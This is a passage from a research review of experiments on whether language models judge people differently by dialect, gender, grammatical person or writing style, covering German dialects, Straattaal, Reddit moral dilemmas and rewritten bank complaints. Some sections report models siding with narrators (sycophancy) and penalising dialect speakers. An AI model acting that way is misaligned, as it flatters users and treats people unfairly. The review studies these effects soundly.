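Kondapally and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B to give the AAE version of a tweet the same score it had given the mainstream version. When the model rated the two versions separately, the bias shrank for half of the traits and grew for others. When it rated them side by side, the bias grew for eight of the twelve traits.

### Dialects outside the United States

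AAE is closely associated with race in the United States, so a reaction to it may not extend to other dialects. Germany's regional dialects are a useful comparison because their speakers are not a racial minority. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) paired each of 350 Wikipedia texts in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German, with a standard German version. They presented the two texts to ten models as the work of Writer A and Writer B.

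In one task, the model assigned ten adjectives to two writers, one using dialect and the other the standard language. Five adjectives fit a stereotype of dialect speakers and five had the opposite meaning. The score is the share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype, plus the share of the other writer's adjectives that have the opposite meaning, minus 1. If both shares are four out of five, the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. GPT-5 Mini scored the maximum of 1.0 for the stereotype "uneducated".

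The model had to assign every adjective to one of the two writers, so even a slight preference produces a perfect score of 1.0 if it is always in the same direction. The scores measure the direction and consistency of the bias, but not its strength.

The models made similar choices when Bui and colleagues asked for practical recommendations, such as which writer should approach a stall hiring psychiatrists and which should approach one hiring farmworkers. Some associations, such as "rural", have a factual basis because German dialects have more speakers outside the cities, but "careless" has no such basis. Germans tend to see dialect speakers as friendly. The models' recommendations matched that view, but when choosing adjectives, the models more often described dialect speakers as unfriendly.

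Bui and colleagues also checked whether the models were treating dialect as bad spelling. The researchers randomly distorted about half of the words in the standard texts and repeated the adjective task. For every trait except friendliness, the models were more biased against real dialect than against the distorted text.

The German results also give better evidence than Hofmann and colleagues' results on how bias varies with model size, because they compare larger and smaller models from the same family. Among the comparisons with a significant difference in dialect bias, the larger model was more biased in 18 of 20 for adjectives and in all 22 for recommendations.

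*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) shows that some models can guess at a writer's background from single words. Straattaal, or "street language", mixes Dutch with words from languages such as Sranan and Moroccan heritage languages. The researchers gave seven models a list of Straattaal and standard Dutch words and asked them to assign each word to one of two names, only one of which was typical of people with a migration background. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.80 for linking Straattaal with the migrant name, but Qwen3-30B scored only 0.05. The study's 83 Dutch participants also strongly linked Straattaal with the migrant name. Associating a word with a group could lead to a low opinion of that group, though the association is not itself a low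 opinion. The participants also rated Straattaal 44 points lower than standard Dutch on a 100-point scale from negative to positive.

Arabic provides weaker evidence. Eida, Dolan and colleagues (2026), in *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others*, compared the prestigious Egyptian Arabic of Cairo with Sa'idi, which many Egyptians regard as rural and uneducated. They wrote 134 sets of sentences, each with a Cairene version, a Sa'idi version and one containing a nonsense form, and recorded which version each of five models rated most probable. Four models ranked the Cairene version first about 80% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B did so about 50% of the time. When the Cairene version ranked first, the Sa'idi version ranked above the nonsense one in about 90% of cases, so the models could distinguish Sa'idi from nonsense.

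A sentence's probability measures how familiar its form is to the model, not what the model associates with the speaker. In Hofmann and colleagues' tests, larger models found AAE more predictable but still had stronger stereotypes about its speakers. The Arabic study therefore shows that models favour a prestigious dialect, which also slightly reduced some models' accuracy on exam questions, but it cannot show that they associate Sa'idi speakers with worse traits. The German study can show this kind of bias against dialect speakers, and its results mean that the bias is not limited to dialects tied to race in the United States.

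### Naming the dialect

Bui and colleagues also tried describing a writer, for example as someone who "writes in Alemannic German dialect", instead of quoting the writer's text. The description usually produced more bias than the text. Where the two conditions differed significantly, it did so in 70% of cases for adjectives and 88% for recommendations. Oldenhof and colleagues likewise found stronger associations when the prompt named Straattaal and the ethnic categories.

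Bui and colleagues and Kondapally and colleagues both contrast this with the work of Hofmann and colleagues, who found overt bias weaker than covert bias. But Hofmann and colleagues' overt prompts named a race, while those in the later studies named a dialect. Developers have worked hard to stop models from insulting racial groups, and they may not have extended that work to people described as dialect speakers. Törnberg's results fit this explanation. All 19 models rated people with typically Black first names slightly more hireable than people with typically White names, by 3 points on average, but rated AAE writers less hireable by 31 points.

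Labeling a text as dialect in the prompt may also strengthen the effect of a model's associations with that dialect, since they can have only a weak effect when the model cannot clearly identify the dialect from the text alone.

Naming the dialect did not always increase bias against AAE, although Kondapally and colleagues say in their discussion that it did for all models and traits. In their side-by-side ratings, naming it increased the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini. When models rated the tweets separately, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B were less biased with the label than without it.

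This matters for anyone who tries to protect narrators by telling a model about their dialect. Ullasci and colleagues tested a different instruction, which told models to judge only the content and ignore dialect and stereotypes. Another language model scored the answers for bias from 1 to 10. The gap in scores between AAE and mainstream texts fell from 2.03 to 0.67 for Claude Haiku but rose from 1.19 to 1.47 for Llama 3.2. Asking Llama to reason step by step about possible bias widened the gap further, to 1.95. These figures are only a rough guide because the scoring model may have biases of its own, but an instruction that helps one model can't be assumed to help another.

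### Convictions and death sentences

Hofmann and colleagues came closest to testing moral verdicts with two imaginary trials. In the first, the prompt said that a person was accused of an unspecified crime, and the model chose between "convicted" and "acquitted". In the second, the person had committed first-degree murder, and the model chose between a life sentence and a death sentence. In both trials, the only evidence was one of the tweets, presented as the defendant's statement.

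| Outcome | AAE | Mainstream English | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convicted | 68.7% | 62.1% | 6.6 points |
| Sentenced to death | 27.7% | 22.8% | 4.9 points |

All four models on which the test could be run showed the gap in convictions. All except T5 also showed the gap in death sentences, and the exception came from one of T5's smaller versions.

The researchers calculated these rates after adjusting each outcome's probability for how likely the model found it without any tweet, so they are not the rates at which the models would have written "convicted" or "death". Suppose a model gives "convicted" a probability of 20% with no tweet and 30% with one. That can count as a conviction because the tweet made conviction more likely, even though the model still favours acquittal by 70% to 30%. The adjustment is a sensible way to detect whether a text pushes the model towards an outcome,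 but it may make the models look more likely to convict than they are.

More importantly, the tweets had nothing to do with any crime. A tweet about bad dreams gives a model no reason to convict or acquit, so the model has no relevant facts to weigh against the dialect. It does have such facts when a narrator describes what they did.

Suppose that AAE always multiplies the odds of conviction by about 1.34, the factor that takes 62.1% to 68.7%. If the facts alone gave a 50% chance of conviction, AAE would raise it to 57%, but if they gave a 5% chance, AAE would raise it to only 6.6%. On this assumption, dialect matters most when the facts leave the verdict open. The effect could also be larger than this when the model reads a description of the act, because it might misread the dialect and get the facts wrong.

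Nor does a worse opinion of a speaker always lead to a harsher verdict, as Kurinec and Weaver's results with mock jurors show.

Evidence conflicts on whether newer models associate African American English (AAE) with crime. In Törnberg's tests, Llama 4 Maverick associated 22% of the AAE introductions with prison and none of the mainstream ones, but Törnberg presents this as an extreme case. When Ullasci and colleagues asked whether an author was likely to get into trouble, all three models answered "unlikely" for nearly every text in either dialect.

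The 14-point gap in credibility may matter more to someone describing a quarrel than any association with crime, because the model usually has only the narrator's word for what happened. A model that rates AAE narrators as less credible would tend to reject their complaints, but it might still accept their admissions of fault. Tweets and self-introductions can't reveal this pattern. Testing for it requires stories in which the narrator describes the conduct to be judged, and the style changes while the facts stay the same.

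## Experiments that retell everyday moral dilemmas

Unlike the tweets, posts on r/AmItheAsshole describe the conduct that the model has to judge. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts from the first three months of 2025 and had Gemini 2.5 Flash edit each one in eleven ways, all designed to leave the underlying conflict unchanged. Four other models, all released in 2024 or 2025, then gave verdicts on the original and edited versions.

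### Eleven edits

Three of the edits change the surface of the story, two change the point of view, and six add a cue about who deserves the blame. The researchers call these last six persuasion.

| Family | Edit | Example | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Remove a minor sentence | The narrator's height and weight | 7.9% |
| Surface | Change a trivial detail | The conversation now happens over breakfast | 6.9% |
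| Surface | Add an irrelevant sentence | The weather was unusually warm | 8.1% |
| Point of view | First person, no forum terms | "AITA" becomes "Am I at fault" | 21.3% |
| Point of view | Neutral third person | "I" becomes "the main person" | 27.3% |
| Persuasion | Narrator admits a habit | "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" | 12.1% |
| Persuasion | Others blame the narrator | "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 11.6% |
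| Persuasion | Narrator accepts blame | "I feel like I messed up here" | 10.5% |
| Persuasion | Narrator denies blame | "I don't think I did anything wrong here" | 11.0% |
| Persuasion | Other party has a bad habit | "They've done this kind of thing before" | 10.6% |
| Persuasion | Others support the narrator | "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 9.1% |

The models reacted similarly to the surface and persuasion edits but differed in their response to a new point of view.

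| Model | Surface | Point of view | Persuasion | Reported noise floor | One more identical run (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% | 2.8–5.5% |

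The last column is the fairest baseline for the flip rates. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared the verdict on each edited story with the majority verdict from three runs of the original. A fourth run of the original would differ from that majority about one-third as often as their floor suggests when the verdict is nearly certain, and two-thirds as often when it is a toss-up. By this estimate, the point-of-view and persuasion edits affected every model, and the surface edits affected every model except perhaps DeepSeek V3.

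At least one of the surface edits was not trivial. It deleted the narrator's age, sex, height and weight from a story about body image, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict. Two reviewers checked 100 edited texts and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict. One reviewer noticed unintended changes in 19 texts and the other in 8. Their overall agreement rate implies that only one text was on both lists, so small changes like these are evidently easy to miss.

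Irrelevant text may matter more when it carries emotion. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short anecdotes before 250 dilemmas from the same forum, such as a pleasant one about a picnic or an unpleasant one about a foul smell. They measured the probability of each verdict instead of counting how often the verdict changed. In the most extreme combination of model and verdict, unpleasant anecdotes moved the probability by 28 percentage points on average, but the direction varied across models. Three of the four models had only three or four billion parameters, so larger models may be less affected.

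### Which verdicts are fragile

A model is more likely to change its verdict after an edit if its verdicts on the original story vary. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 15 verdicts from each model on each of 200 stories. Their statistical model predicted a flip in 15% to 25% of cases, depending on the language model, when the verdicts were nearly unanimous, and in 35% to 55% when they split about 10 to 5. An effect of dialect or education would probably also be largest in these borderline stories.

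Verdicts that nobody was at fault flipped most often, on either of the two rates the paper gives for them, 30.2% and 54.0%. The higher rate comes from a set that also includes 50.6% for verdicts that everyone was at fault, 29.8% for verdicts against only the narrator, and 8.9% for verdicts against only the other party. That set can't be right for the eleven edits as a whole. Verdicts against only the other party made up 55.6% of the originals, so even if all the others had flipped at 29.8%, the lowest rate among them, the overall rate would be about 18%, but the paper reports 12.4%. The 30.2% rate is therefore more plausible.

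Of all flips after the eleven edits, 58% reversed whether the narrator got any blame, the answer a narrator cares about most. The share was only 28% for GPT-4.1, which often moved between neighbouring verdicts, but 78% for Qwen2.5, which seldom used intermediate verdicts. About 7% of all edited stories produced such a reversal. More reversals went towards blaming the narrator (5,426) than towards clearing them (3,283).

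### The caffeinated tea

In one story, the narrator's girlfriend suffers severe anxiety after drinking caffeine. One day she asks for a cup of Earl Grey, and the narrator asks whether she is sure and gently tries to dissuade her. She is upset, feels judged, and worries that if she became anxious later, she couldn't talk to the narrator about it.

Three of the four models first blamed nobody, and the fourth blamed the girlfriend. To help the narrator, Gemini replaced the story's closing question, "Am I the asshole for questioning her decision??", with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." But three models then blamed the narrator alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called the behaviour "paternalistic", and Qwen2.5 called it "judgmental and unsupportive". Across all the edits, this story produced 26 flips, 24 of which changed whether the narrator got any blame.

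Self-justification also backfired on average, raising the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. Together, the three edits meant to help narrators moved 1,404 verdicts towards blame and 938 away from it. Part of this imbalance arises because most narrators were cleared before the edits, so more verdicts could move towards blame. Reporting that other people blamed the narrator caused the largest shift, raising the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator by 4.3 points.

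Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspect. But the edits also removed details, which could explain the harsher verdicts. Gemini was instructed to remove anything that contradicted the new sentence, and in one story it deleted "I felt bad for blowing up". Remorse is a reasonable ground for a milder verdict, so deleting it could justify a harsher one. In the tea story, the edit both added confidence and removed the narrator's doubt.

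Other persuasion edits add information. For example, a narrator who admits to having reacted this way before is describing a pattern of conduct, which a judge should take into account. The 10.8% flip rate therefore includes both reasonable responses to new evidence and responses to the narrator's presentation. Of the six edits, denying blame and accepting blame come closest to changing only the delivery, because some people habitually apologise and others assert themselves. But even these edits change what the narrator says about the conflict, which a change of dialect or grammar need not do.

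### Changing the request

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also left the story alone and changed the request. Their default prompt asked for a verdict followed by an explanation. One alternative asked for the explanation first. Another moved the instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that developers use to tell a model how to behave. The last sent only the story, as an ordinary user might, and a language model then sorted the free-form answers into the five verdicts. On 100 unedited stories, the verdicts differed from those under the default prompt at these rates:

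| Model | Explanation first | System prompt | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30% | 21% | 69% |

The researchers conclude that the format of the request matters more than any edit to the story, but they tested the two on different samples. For the format tests, they chose equal numbers of stories in which GPT-4.1 had blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone or nobody. As a result, only a quarter of those stories had the most stable verdict, compared with more than half of the full set. The format clearly matters, but the comparison with the edits exaggerates its effect.

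The result without instructions is the most relevant to ordinary users. On the 100 unedited stories, verdicts blaming only the narrator fell from 38.2% under the default prompt to 9.2% without instructions. The models often offered sympathy and practical advice instead of a judgment. Part of the drop may come from how the answers were sorted, because the sorting model found no verdict in 40% of a checked sample, while people found none in 15% to 19%. The model agreed with people much more often on whether an answer blamed the narrator. On that simpler question, across the full format sample of 1,200 original and edited stories, 775 verdicts changed from blaming the narrator to clearing them, and 100 changed the other way. People who paste in a story without instructions therefore get more lenient verdicts than those measured in most experiments. When a model clears nearly everyone, a narrator's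 style has less room to change the verdict, though it could still affect the tone of the advice.

Models that reason at length before answering were not much more consistent. In the cleanest comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three structured formats in 69.2% of cases with extended thinking and 67.8% without. The figures were 61.3% for DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, and 58.6% for its ordinary counterpart, V3. OpenAI's o3-mini was far more consistent than GPT-4.1, at 78.4% compared with 58.9%, but the two models differ in more than reasoning.

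The reasoning models rechecked their conclusions most often on the stories where their verdicts were least stable. The verdicts agreed in 37.9% of cases where the models rechecked under all three formats, compared with 76.2% where they never rechecked. Hard stories probably cause both the rechecking and the disagreement, so these figures don't show that rechecking makes a verdict worse.

### What the point-of-view edits changed

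Point-of-view edits flipped 24.3% of verdicts, but most of this instability appeared without any change of perspective. The original posts are already in the first person, and the first-person edit mainly removed the forum's vocabulary and ended with a question about fault. That edit flipped 21.3% of verdicts, and moving to the third person raised the rate by only six points.

Differences in the prompts could explain much of the change in verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva state at one point that all versions received identical instructions, but the prompts in their appendix differ. For an original post, they named the subreddit and asked whether the poster was "the asshole". For the first-person version, they called the text an ethical dilemma and offered labels such as "At_Fault". These questions can have different answers, since someone who accidentally scrapes a borrowed car is at fault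 for the scratch but hasn't necessarily behaved badly. Just moving or reordering the instructions changed more than a fifth of verdicts in the format tests, so new labels and a new question could have changed many here.

The third-person version did alter the style. Its instructions required "clear and neutral language", so a casual post lost its informal tone as well as its first-person narration. In one example, a narrator writes that an ex "gave me his old gaming chair cuz I needed one". In the retelling, the main person's partner gave them an old gaming chair, with no slang and no mention of the partner's sex. The printed retelling also omits that the narrator needed a chair and that the ex's remark about keeping it came after the break-up, although the table may have shortened both texts. The timing of the remark matters because the dispute is over who owns the chair.

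The 27.3% flip rate for third-person retellings therefore combines the effects of perspective, register, gender, forum vocabulary and the wording of the request, and possibly of some facts changing in the retelling. To isolate register, a researcher would need to keep the story in the first person, use the same prompt throughout and change only how casual the writing is.

### Gender and grammatical person

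Other experiments have tested some of these factors separately. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 11,270 posts from the forum to make the narrator and the other party each a man or a woman. Four models then decided whether the narrator was at fault.

| Model | Flips | Flips that favoured women | Group gap | Disagreement between identical runs (estimate) |
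|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 6.3% | 64% | 1.7 points | 6–12% |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 73% | 4.8 points | 10–20% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.2% | 73% | 2.4 points | 2–4% |
| Qwen-32B | 19.1% | 64% | 5.2 points | 9–16% |

To get the estimates in the last column, the researchers ran 150 stories five times each. For GPT-5 mini, a single run matched the majority verdict in 90% to 93% of cases, which implies that two identical runs disagree in roughly 10% to 20%. Its flip rate of 10.7% is no higher than that, so the rate alone would not be evidence of a gender effect. The direction of the flips is evidence of one, because 3,502 favoured women and 1,326 went the other way.

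The other party's sex affected the verdicts more than the narrator's did. In one story, a man refuses to move near his partner's university because he doubts that the degree will be worth the rent and student debt. All four models cleared him when the partner was a boyfriend, but three blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend. Across the stories, making the other party a woman multiplied the odds of blame by 2.7 to 9.2, depending on the model, while making the narrator a woman lowered the odds by 9% to 52%. Blame rates can still differ by only a few percentage points between groups, because most verdicts are so clear that even a ninefold change in the odds rarely reverses them.

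Changing one partner's sex also turns some same-sex couples into different-sex couples. Even after Sharma and colleagues left out the romantic conflicts, all four models still blamed narrators more when the other party was a woman. Removing gender from a story, as the third-person retelling of the gaming chair story did, could therefore change some verdicts by itself.

Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026), in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, tested the effect of grammatical person using single sentences and one fixed prompt. They wrote 27 versions of each of 550 sentences, such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard", varying the subject's person, number and gender. Nine models labelled the resulting 14,850 sentences fair or unfair.

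When only the grammatical person changed, all the models called third-person sentences fair more often than second-person ones, and first-person sentences usually fell in between. Fernandes and colleagues suspect that models learned to associate "you" with commands and confrontations. Alternatively, a model may take "you" to mean itself, which would make "You deserve a raise from your company" an odd claim. This misunderstanding about who is involved could not arise when a narrator writes "I".

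Most models also favoured sentences about non-binary people over those about women, and sentences about women over those about men. The sizes of these gaps are unreliable because the paper gives identical figures for Grok 4 and the much smaller LLaMA 3.1 8B in two of the comparisons, which suggests a copying error. The markers also made some sentences unnatural, as in "They, a non-binary person, deserve a raise". Mentioning an identity irrelevant to the claim may bring discrimination to mind, which a narrator's style would rarely do so directly.

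### Translation

Translating a story changes nearly every word but aims to keep the events the same. In *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2025) found that translating 847 posts from the forum changed the verdicts of language models. The five models they tested were also more lenient than Reddit users. The verdicts could have changed because the models read the story in another language or because they reasoned in one.

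The same researchers, Li, Kang and De Bie, later separated the effects of the story's language and the reasoning language in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026). They gave nine models each story in English or Chinese and told them to reason in English or Chinese, testing all four combinations. Changing the reasoning language moved the share of narrators blamed by an average of 7.2 percentage points, and changing the story's language moved it by 3.5 points, counting increases and decreases alike. Reasoning in Chinese generally made the models more lenient, while translating the story made some models harsher and others milder.

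Li and colleagues told the models to act as native Chinese speakers when reasoning in Chinese, so the models may partly have been playing a role. Their reasoning was also only about a quarter as long in characters. Chinese needs fewer characters to express the same content, but the models may also have deliberated less. A second set of 1,048 Chinese dilemmas gave almost the same two averages. Li and colleagues caution against comparing the two sets directly, because Reddit posts and formal Chinese prose differ in register as well as language.

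The result suggests that a narrator's style could change a model's verdict even when the model understands the story. The model might imitate a casual story's register when reasoning about it, and reach a different verdict for that reason. Tests of reading comprehension would not detect this. The experiment does not test this possibility, since English and Chinese differ far more than two registers of English do.

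### Siding with the narrator

A third-person retelling can also reveal whether a model favours the person who is asking. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, compared first-person posts with neutral third-person versions, using only posts in which the top Reddit comment had blamed the narrator. Their score is

score = ½ + ½ × (H − S)

where H is the share of stories in which the model blames the narrator more in the third-person version, and S is the share in which it blames the narrator less. A score of 0.5 means that neither version favours the narrator overall.

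GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, which shows little or no lean towards the narrator on this test. Llama 4 Scout, an older model, scored 0.56, so the stories in which it judged a first-person narrator more leniently outnumbered the opposite cases by 12 percentage points. Because changes in opposite directions cancel out in this score, the newer models' verdicts may still change often when someone retells a story.

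Telling a model to change only its manner could bring the lean back. Isley and colleagues asked two of the models to be more receptive, meaning to show that they had considered the user's view even if they disagreed. On 200 posts, Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models instead judged first and then reworded the judgment more receptively, so that the wording could not influence it, the scores were 0.48 and 0.50.

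Training can make verdicts steadier without making them sounder. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma-4 model to argue about dilemmas from classic novels. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments and compared them in pairs, and the training rewarded the ones it judged best. The researchers then tested the model on dilemmas from other sources:

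| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Model sides with the narrator whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the assumptions in the user's question | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

After training, the model was less than half as likely to change its verdict when the options swapped places. It still cleared both parties to the same conflict almost as often as before, and it became slightly worse at identifying the moral of a fable. Its answers used more words such as "must" and "should", which made it sound more decisive.

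Showing the untrained model four worked examples reduced order flips to 2.1% and siding with both narrators to 26.8%, but the model then accepted the user's assumptions in 29.0% of posts. An auditor who tested only whether verdicts stay the same when the option order or writing style changes could therefore approve a model that has become easier to mislead.

### Dialect, age and education

No published experiment appears to have compared verdicts on everyday moral dilemmas rewritten in different dialects or in the styles of people of different ages or education levels. Sharma and colleagues changed only gender and left race, class and age to future work. Even if their experiment covered those traits, it would test the effect of stating that the narrator is, say, sixteen, rather than the effect of writing like a sixteen-year-old.

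The existing results can't fill this gap. The surface edits show that changing a sentence or less can flip some verdicts, but a dialect rewrite changes words throughout the story. If such a rewrite flipped 15% of verdicts, the cause might be the dialect or just the amount of rewording. A second rewrite that changes as many words but keeps the original style would help distinguish the two. For age and education, the closest evidence comes from consumer complaints, which Priest rewrote in different styles before asking models what the customer should receive.

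## Experiments that rewrite complaints by age, education and class

In a complaint about a bank, as in a post on r/AmItheAsshole, one party tells the story and someone else decides who was in the wrong. Haendler and Heimer (2025), in *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services*, analysed nearly two million complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US federal agency, and found that successful ones paid out $1,470 on average. When the agency checked companies' responses more closely, payouts rose, but consumers of high social status gained more than others. Haendler and Heimer take this as a sign that financial knowledge and the ability to argue one's own case matter a great deal.

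Presentation also seems to affect outcomes. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, estimated from 1,134,512 CFPB complaints that writing with the help of a language model raises the chance of a favourable outcome by 6.9 percentage points. A model can add arguments as well as polish, so that estimate doesn't isolate the effect of style. In three online experiments with 1,010 Americans, however, they found that better presentation made relief more likely even when the facts stayed the same. Priest asked whether language models that decide complaints also respond to style.

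### How Priest set up the test

Priest took real complaints from the CFPB's public database and had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, each rewrite every complaint in 36 guises. Each guise combined one of two ages (young or old), one of three places (urban, suburban or rural), one of two levels of education (high school or college) and one of three social classes. Priest instructed the models to change vocabulary, sentence structure and tone, but no fact, amount, date or allegation.

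Three systems then chose among no action, a correction without payment, and money. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each judged their own rewrites and gave a single answer. Jev, a specialised model from TypeSafe, judged both sets and gave a probability for each remedy. According to the prompt, banks pay money in about 3% of cases, but GPT-4o-mini awarded it in 8.6% and GPT-5-mini in 11.4%.

Priest numbers the remedies 0, 1 and 2 and calls them tiers. For Jev, the main outcome is

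expected tier = probability of a correction + 2 × probability of money

A complaint with a 60% chance of no action, a 30% chance of a correction and a 10% chance of money scores 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. This score can reflect a shift too small to change the most likely remedy.

With 36 guises and three systems, a researcher could easily find some difference by chance and report only that one. To prevent this, Priest first explored 2,000 complaints, then recorded the main hypotheses and the analysis (called pre-registration) before rewriting another 1,000, and ran the analysis on those once. The pre-registration covers the direction of the style effects but not the analyses of how often people would receive money, which Priest chose after seeing the main results.

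### Gaps between groups

Complaints rewritten in older, college-educated or higher-class styles received slightly more generous remedies. In GPT-4o-mini's rewrites, Jev's expected tier was 0.014 higher for old than for young styles, 0.006 higher for college than for high school, and 0.008 higher for high than for low social class. All six pre-registered tests on this score matched the predictions, as did three of the six tests on Jev's most likely remedy. Place made no detectable difference.

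GPT-4o-mini's own decisions had larger gaps, of 0.032 tiers for education and 0.026 for class. A gap of 0.032 would result if changing the style from high school to college moved 32 of every 1,000 complaints up one tier and left the rest where they were.

GPT-4o-mini also had the largest monetary gap on the held-out complaints, 0.47 percentage points for education. It awarded money to roughly 8.9% of the college versions and 8.4% of the high school versions. When Priest added the 2,000 exploratory complaints, the largest gap was 0.84 points, for class. The finding that every gap was within half a point therefore holds only for the held-out complaints. However, the exploratory data may exaggerate the effects that Priest chose to test because of those data.

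If each extra award were worth the average payout that Haendler and Heimer found, these two gaps would cost the disadvantaged group about $7 and $12 per complaint. The lower award rate was still at least 91% of the higher one, whereas US regulators treat a ratio below 80% as a warning sign of discrimination in hiring.

### Decisions for individuals

Some versions of a single complaint differ by much more than the average. Priest set Jev's threshold for an award so that Jev granted awards as often as the GPT model that had written the rewrites.

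| System | Versions awarded money | Pairs of versions with different monetary decisions | If one version wins money, chance that another does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 3.8% | 22% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 6.3% | 28% |
| Jev, on GPT-4o-mini's rewrites | 8.6% | 3.3% | 19% |
| Jev, on GPT-5-mini's rewrites | 11.4% | 2.6% | 11% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, as half the share of pairs that disagree divided by the share of versions that win money. It matters because most complaints get no money in any style, which keeps the overall disagreement low. A person whose complaint won money from GPT-4o-mini had about a one-in-five chance of losing it with another version of the same complaint. Across all 36 guises, GPT-4o-mini's monetary decision varied for 14.6% of complaints and GPT-5-mini's for 22.9%.

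Some of this variation could be noise. When Priest sent GPT-4o-mini identical texts again on a later day, the model chose a different remedy for 2.8% of them. Two style versions of a complaint were 0.147 tiers apart on average. A pair can be at most two tiers apart, so at least 7% of pairs must have received different remedies. Rewording therefore changed GPT-4o-mini's decisions more often than repetition did. Priest reports no repeat test for GPT-5-mini, so that model's higher instability may be partly random.

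### Where the variation comes from

Because Jev judged both models' rewrites, Priest could use its answers to separate the effect of a guise from the effect of rewording in general. The distance in the table below is how much probability would have to move between remedies to make two of Jev's answers identical. For example, answers of 70/20/10 and 60/25/15 are 0.10 apart.

| Difference between the two answers | Average distance |
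|---|---|
| None: Jev scores the same text twice | 0.021 |
| The remedies appear in reverse order | 0.058 |
| Another model wrote the text, in the same guise | 0.091 |
| Another model wrote the text, in a different guise | 0.092 |

When a different model had rewritten the complaint, changing the guise as well had almost no additional effect. For 15% of texts, Jev did not choose the same remedy under all six orders of the options.

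Priest also divided up the variation in Jev's probability of awarding money among versions of the same complaint:

- 47% came from which model did the rewriting, which shifted all the guises of a complaint together.
- 39% was specific to one guise in one model's rewrite of one complaint.
- 12% came from the order of the options and from randomness.
- 1.6% came from effects of the guise that appeared in both models' rewrites.

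Nearly all of that 1.6% came from styles that helped with some complaints but not others. The average advantage of one style over another, which produces the gaps between groups, accounted for only 0.04%.

The 1.6% could understate the effect of style. Each model wrote each guise only once, so the 39% includes both chance differences in wording and any style effect that appeared in just one model's rewrites. Priest thinks the 39% is mostly chance wording, but the design can't separate the two.

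Many of the experiments on moral dilemmas compared an original post with a version edited by a language model. Given the 47%, some of the flips they found may come from how the model tends to edit. Priest's gaps between groups avoid this problem because they compare guises written by the same rewriter.

### Delivery, structure and content

To find out what the deciding models were reacting to, Priest had Jev rate every text on 19 attributes and sorted the attributes into three families. Delivery includes vocabulary, grammar, formality and politeness. Structure includes chronology, the quality of the argument and the clarity of the request. Content includes the evidence, the harm and the alleged error by the bank. Three automatic measures, including sentence length, also counted as delivery.

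The rewrites mostly changed delivery. The guise explained 73% of the variation in vocabulary between versions of the same complaint, 71% in formality, 58% in grammar and 26% in chronology. It explained at most 2.3% of the variation in any content attribute.

Priest then used a method called the Gelbach decomposition to divide GPT-4o-mini's gaps among the attributes. For each attribute, it calculates

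part of the gap explained = difference in the attribute between the guises × association of the attribute with the decision, holding the guise and the other attributes constant

If college versions scored 0.3 higher on vocabulary, for instance, and each point of vocabulary went with a remedy 0.02 tiers higher, vocabulary would explain 0.006 tiers of the education gap. The Gelbach method estimates the effects of all the attributes at once, so their order doesn't change the result. If they were added to the analysis one at a time, the first of grammar and vocabulary to be added would get the credit for both, because good grammar and a rich vocabulary tend to occur together.

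| Part of GPT-4o-mini's gap, in tiers | Education | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| Structure | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Content | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Not explained | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Whole gap (parts may not add up because of rounding) | 0.032 | 0.026 |

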